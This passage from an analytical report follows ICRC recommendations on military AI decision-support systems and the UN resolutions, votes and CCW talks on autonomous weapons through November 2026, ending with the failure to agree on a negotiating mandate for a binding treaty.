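Recommendation 13 applies most directly to the officer with the ranked list. For both attacks and detention, the ICRC says users "must assess information from all sources reasonably available" and must not base a legal assessment solely on the AI output. The officer would have to check other intelligence for evidence that the building is a home or a clinic, and a 20-second limit would make that impossible.

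Comparing the software's score with the drone footage is not an independent check if the software has already used that footage. In Recommendation 2, the ICRC asks developers to show users how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight each dataset carries and how recent it is, which helps with this problem. But the ICRC acknowledges that such an explanation may be impossible for complex machine-learning systems.

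Recommendation 7 extends a duty that states already have. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to examine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful. The ICRC says states must include an AI-DSS in these reviews if it forms part of a weapon or of the process for using one. Reviewers would have to consider the software's technical features and how tired or hurried people respond to it, and repeat the review when armed forces put it to a new use. For other AI-DSS involved in decisions to use force or detain people, the ICRC asks states only to "consider" a review, at least as good practice.

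Recommendation 15 concerns what soldiers call tactical patience, which means deliberately slowing down at certain points in planning so that people have time to think. This conflicts with the main reason for buying the software, which is to decide faster than the enemy. The recommendation is also one of the mildest of the 16. The ICRC says only that armed forces "should consider" how to maintain the practice, and proposes no minimum time for reviewing a target, even though speed turns approval into a formality in the example.

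The ICRC is strictest about nuclear weapons. Recommendation 9 asks users to decide whether a task suits an AI-DSS before deciding how to use one, and says that such systems must never be part of nuclear command and control. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a separate, less strict resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it.

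### Guterres's report and the second resolution

Thirty-one states, not including the United States, replied to Guterres by the April 2025 deadline. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), published as A/80/78 in June, shows that some preferred a legally binding framework, while others saw no need for new legal measures at present. Many stressed human control, but others found terms such as "meaningful human control" too poorly defined. Several states wanted any discussion of military AI to include autonomous weapons, although the resolution focused on other areas.

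Guterres wrote that reported uses of AI in current conflicts raised concerns about human control and that important questions about how the law applies remained open. He recommended that the Assembly take concrete steps at its next session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He did not ask for a treaty on it, although he had asked for one on autonomous weapons.

In September 2025 South Korea convened a Security Council debate on AI, at which the ICRC again asked states to preserve human control and judgement in decisions that put people's lives and dignity at risk. In the title of its published statement, the ICRC said that AI must not go to the battlefield "without oversight and regulation". At the First Committee in October, Gisel extended the request to decisions that put people's liberty at risk, which include decisions about detention (*UN General Assembly 80th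 session*). He also pointed states to the 16 recommendations and urged them to support follow-up to Guterres's report.

The Netherlands and South Korea followed up with a cautious draft, which became resolution 80/58. It provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to the ICRC, and a written factual summary by UNODA. The Dutch delegate called this a step-by-step approach with no fixed endpoint, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The plan fell well short of the dedicated process that Guterres had recommended.

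Reaching Critical Will recorded the committee vote on 6 November 2025 as 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions, while Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, put the votes in favour at 166. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations reported that Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and that Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

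The paragraph convening the Geneva exchanges had broader support than the one convening the New York consultations on autonomous weapons a year earlier. In committee, 148 states voted for it and 6 abstained, compared with 133 and 19 for the earlier paragraph. One likely reason is that the Geneva exchanges competed less directly with the GGE.

### Why the United States and Russia voted against

The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but now rejected any effort by the UN to "assert control over AI". In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said the text risked leading towards a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. It called attempts to settle AI's future at the UN a gross violation of sovereignty that would stifle innovation, and said that, outside the UN, it would discuss the subject with other countries.

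Three days of talks and a factual summary impose no controls, so the American objection makes sense only as a worry about later steps. The sponsors' refusal to say where the process should end may have won over hesitant states, but it could not reassure a government with that worry.

Russia had voted against both resolutions, for different reasons. Its delegate told the committee that the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western approach built on "responsible use", according to UN Transcripts. Russia argued that criteria such as human-centred and trustworthy AI have no basis in IHL and lack general agreement. It also objected to the references to human rights law, the role given to NGOs and industry, and what it saw as exaggerated risks. It argued that the New York consultations had only repeated familiar positions, and that the UN Disarmament Commission, a consensus-based advisory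 body of all member states, could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

Other governments shared some of these complaints. Iran found "responsible application" ambiguous. India (2025) voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraphs about human rights law, which it does not accept as a source of obligations in armed conflict. India's objection applies less to the ICRC's recommendations because they rest mainly on IHL, though Russia's objection to "human-centred" criteria bears on how the ICRC describes its own approach.

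Russia and the ICRC agree that people should keep control over weapons that use AI, but they disagree about who decides what control means. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) said that states should choose the forms of control themselves, that direct control should not be the only option, and that there were no convincing grounds for additional restrictions. Under that approach, a state could count an officer's 20-second approval as sufficient control.

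### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

States, experts and NGOs met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first UN gathering devoted to military AI. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Its absence mattered because the systems under discussion included the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the February to April airstrikes.

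Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths, much as the ICRC had argued. They considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on any of these, and Klare reported that Russia adamantly opposed binding measures. Most agreed only that further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to work out possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

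## The third resolution and the end of the 2026 target, October 2025 to November 2026

When the First Committee met in October 2025, the deadline in the joint appeal was a little over a year away, and states had not begun to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC gave the committee a speech and a longer working paper that month, and it asked for more in one than in the other.

### The speech and the working paper

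Gisel spoke on 17 October and devoted one sentence to autonomous weapons, compared with five paragraphs the year before. He sided with the states that wanted to build on the GGE's "promising work" and "move quickly to negotiate a legally binding instrument". He did not mention a target year, the two bans or any role for the General Assembly. The UN's copy of the speech, the ICRC's *Statement to the First Committee* (2025), is shorter in places but contains the same request, also without a year.

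In the working paper, the ICRC repeated the joint appeal and its target date, as well as the two bans and the restrictions it had proposed in 2021. It also wanted states to work through both the CCW and the General Assembly.

| ICRC text | Date for a treaty | The GGE's work | Where states should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, October 2024 | By 2026 | Develop the rolling text into the basis of a treaty | "every available avenue" |
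| Video message, May 2025 | No year, but recalls the joint appeal | Rolling text is "a sound basis for negotiations" | "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings" |
| Speech, October 2025 | No year; "move quickly" | Build on the GGE's "promising work" | Names only the GGE |
| Working paper, October 2025 | By 2026 | Develop the rolling text as "the basis of a new legally binding instrument" | "all available channels, including the CCW and the General Assembly" |

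The ICRC did not explain the difference in either text. Since it submitted both to the same session, leaving the year out of the speech was not a change of policy. But delegates who only listened to the speech heard a vaguer request than in 2024.

The working paper also welcomed a joint statement from the GGE's September 2025 session, in which 42 states said they were ready to move to negotiations on the basis of the current rolling text. This was a firmer commitment than a vote for one of the Assembly's resolutions, which a government could support while opposing a treaty. Still, 42 is only about a third of the CCW's 128 parties, and under the consensus rule a single objection could block the move to negotiations.

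The ICRC's main precedent for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people is the anti-personnel mine ban, which was losing support. In 2024 Gisel reported one withdrawal, Lithuania's from the cluster munitions convention. A year later he told the committee that six states had announced that they would leave or suspend the mine ban. He asked, "And where would it end? With the Geneva Conventions themselves?"

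The working paper contains the ICRC's best evidence that such bans are worth having. Mines killed or injured an estimated 24,000 people a year in the late 1980s. Since the 1997 treaty, states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and annual casualties have fallen by over 75 percent from their peak in the late 1990s. Some of that fall must be due to wars ending and to clearance that would have happened anyway. Even so, the figures are evidence that a ban can achieve more than a little without the leading military powers, because China, Russia and the United States never joined the treaty.

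### What resolution 80/57 asked for

Austria had submitted its third draft, L.41, three days before Gisel spoke. It had 21 sponsors at first and 31 by the time of the vote, about twice as many as in 2024, though none was a permanent member of the Security Council. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57, which has four operative paragraphs in the United Nations text:

- **Paragraph 1** calls for a comprehensive and inclusive approach and encourages states to hold "further exchanges".
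- **Paragraph 2** stresses the urgent need to deal with these weapons in the context of the CCW, and to bring more states into that treaty.
- **Paragraph 3** calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".
- **Paragraph 4** puts the subject on the agenda for the 2026 session.

The closing phrase of paragraph 3 was the main advance, because neither earlier resolution had asked states to work towards negotiations. But the Assembly did not say when negotiations should start or whether the instrument should be binding, so either a treaty or a political declaration would satisfy the paragraph.

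In return, the sponsors gave up the New York meetings. Resolution 79/62 had set the length, place and participants of the 2025 consultations, but the phrase "further exchanges" specifies none of these. This was close to what Australia had asked for in May on behalf of 21 states, which wanted the work to stay in the GGE. The ICRC had wanted states to use both the GGE and meetings in New York.

The preamble contained more of the ICRC's language. The Assembly mentioned the rolling text for the first time and called it "a significant milestone". As in 2024, it noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty without endorsing them. It also stressed the importance of "the role of humans in the use of force", but a "role" could mean much less than the control the ICRC wants people to keep. The 2026 date and the proposed ban on weapons that target people are missing.

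The sponsors changed the preamble before the committee voted. The UN's copy of the draft affirms that the UN Charter, IHL, human rights law and international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes, apply to autonomous weapons. The adopted text omits criminal law. In 2024, India had objected to the references to criminal law and human rights law. The deletion removes a reminder that commanders are liable for war crimes whatever weapon they use, but it does not change the law. The sponsors also replaced "global security and regional and international stability" with the UN Charter's standard phrase, "international peace and security".

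Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the resolution "a modest approach" that tried to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome. The campaign found it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect what it saw as a clear majority's wish to start negotiations. It wanted the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 to lead to immediate negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so". Such negotiations would not require every party's consent.

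### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will also recorded the votes on individual paragraphs, given here in the order for, against and abstaining:

| Part of the text | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution as a whole | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
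| Preamble, on the international law that applies | 140–0–9 | 147–0–9 |
| Preamble, noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135–3–14 | 140–3–14 |
| Preamble, appreciating the May 2025 consultations | 137–1–15 | 141–1–15 |
| Paragraph 1, on a comprehensive approach | 142–0–10 | 147–0–10 |
| Paragraph 3, on completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 135–5–13 | 138–5–14 |
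| Paragraph 4, returning the subject to the agenda | 140–4–8 | 145–4–8 |

Paragraph 3 drew more votes against than any other paragraph. In 2024 nobody had asked for a separate vote on the corresponding paragraph, which only told the GGE to finish its work, so the opposition was probably to the words about negotiations. This is a partial answer to the complaint that the text was too modest, because a direct call for negotiations would have pleased the campaigners but lost the support of more states.

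In the Assembly, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Opposition doubled from three states in 2024 to six, while abstentions fell from 15 to 7. India, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Fiji and Syria had abstained in 2024 but did not do so again. They may not all have voted in favour, since seven fewer states took part in the vote than in 2024.

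The most important change was that the United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the third. It had been able to support the earlier texts while opposing treaty negotiations because neither referred to the prospect of such negotiations, but resolution 80/57 did. The Trump administration had also taken office between the second and third votes. At the same session, its delegation opposed resolution 80/58, on other military uses of AI, and said it rejected UN attempts to control the technology. Either the new text or the change of administration could explain the vote on autonomous weapons, and both may well have contributed. The earlier US objection to a parallel process in New York cannot explain it, because resolution 80/57 set up no such process.

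In 2024 Russia had argued mainly that the New York consultations would undermine the GGE. The sponsors then dropped the consultations and sent the whole subject to the CCW, the forum Russia prefers, but Russia still voted no. The dispute over forum was real, but Russia's delegate had also told the committee that autumn that there were no convincing grounds for further restrictions on these weapons.

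### A later target and a definite forum

By leaving the matter to the GGE, whose mandate ran until the Review Conference of November 2026, the Assembly had put a treaty by the end of 2026 practically out of reach. The ICRC adjusted its request in an advocacy paper of June 2026, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. It asked states to do three things:

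- strengthen the rolling text further;
- reaffirm the urgency of starting negotiations, including through a First Committee resolution;
- use the Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new CCW protocol.

The joint appeal had set 2026 as the year for finishing a treaty, but the new paper called for negotiations to start that year. The ICRC also took a position on where to negotiate, after avoiding a choice between Geneva and New York since 2023. It now proposed negotiating in the CCW in Geneva, with the General Assembly adding political pressure.

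That was a reasonable choice if the aim was a treaty that included the major military powers, but it gave each of them a veto over starting talks. The ICRC's own examples are mixed. The CCW produced the ban on blinding lasers, which the paper presents as a model of early action, but the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which it also cites, came from negotiations outside the CCW among governments that wanted them.

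Much of the paper restates the 2021 proposal, though the ICRC added that clear rules would spare arms manufacturers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks. It also answered the claim that new weapons are more precise and humane, writing that in today's most technologically advanced conflicts "we have not seen better outcomes for civilians". That is a fair warning against trusting marketing claims, but it does not show how autonomous weapons compare with others, because the devastation in those wars also reflects what commanders chose to attack and how much explosive they used.

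Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their joint appeal on 25 August 2026, a week before the GGE's last session. They said that the risks had grown since 2023 and that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people on their own, which they called a moral red line. According to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, they said that "negotiations must begin now". They added that many of the scientists and engineers who develop such systems had also warned about them.

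Gisel told reporters that armed forces already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Experts cited in Larson (2026), *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, said there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The ICRC's proposed restrictions on weapons that attack radars or vehicles would therefore come after armies had fielded them, but its proposed ban on weapons aimed at people could still come before, as the ban on blinding lasers did.

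### The GGE's report and the 2026 First Committee

The GGE met from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish three years of work. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) welcomed the draft report and said its elements captured "much of the substance" of the discussions and the areas on which states had converged. But it argued that an instrument would need several more elements to address the main problems. In its summary of the paper, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on systems that target humans directly and a rule limiting all others to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks or radars.

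These are central parts of the 2021 proposal and go furthest beyond existing law. The GGE could agree on a text by consensus because it had postponed its hardest disagreements. The ICRC accepted the text as a starting point and hoped to add to it during negotiations, where the states that had kept these rules out would still have a veto.

Nearly 130 countries agreed on the text. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, dated the agreement to Saturday 5 September and described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. After ten years of meetings, the group had agreed on a description of the weapons it was discussing.

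Gisel addressed the First Committee for the ICRC again in October (ICRC, *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee*, 2026). The committee's fourth resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee totals from 2023 to 2026 were 164, 161, 156 and 163. Support had nearly recovered from the 2025 dip, but majorities of this size had not led to negotiations in Geneva in any of those years.

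On 12 November, shortly before the Review Conference, the ICRC (2026) said in the title of a statement by Spoljaric that states "must act to ensure the future of warfare is not handed over to ...".

### The Review Conference

Delegates from more than 120 states came to Geneva in the third week of November. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). On 18 November the ICRC issued another appeal, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which warned states not to delay if people are to keep meaningful control over the use of force.

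Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states supporting a treaty at 98, equal to about three-quarters of the CCW's membership. That figure is not directly comparable with the 42 states that said in September 2025 they were ready to negotiate on a particular text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted states to negotiate a treaty within one year. Even this plan, the most ambitious proposed, would have produced a treaty in late 2027 at the earliest.

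According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, the talks broke down after running through the final night, just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, when delegates could not overcome Russia's objections to a negotiating mandate. The conference settled for a weaker mandate that asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

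The GGE has until 2028 to do this. The conference did not agree to negotiate a new protocol and left the group to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), a blog post for law students in Lausanne, also reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text.

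News reports differ on how far the United States was responsible for the weaker result. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed it to Russia in its summary. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed it to opposition from big arms producers "like the US and Russia". The two accounts are compatible if both governments resisted a binding mandate and only Russia was still holding out on the final night. US opposition alone would have been enough to block such a mandate, and the United States had already voted against "future negotiations" a year earlier.

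The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. In 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they want the instrument itself. Its legal status is still undecided. Because the group works by consensus, a state that opposes a treaty can bargain over every rule in the text and still block a recommendation to make it binding. In 2028 supporters may have a weak text that everyone accepts and no agreement to turn it into law.

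The ICRC had asked the conference in June to launch negotiations on a protocol, but the conference did not do so. It is unclear how the ICRC judges the outcome. Spoljaric spoke at the Security Council on 24 November, three days after the talks ended, in a debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. In its title for her statement, the ICRC (2026) repeated its long-standing demand that nothing used in war should take the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".
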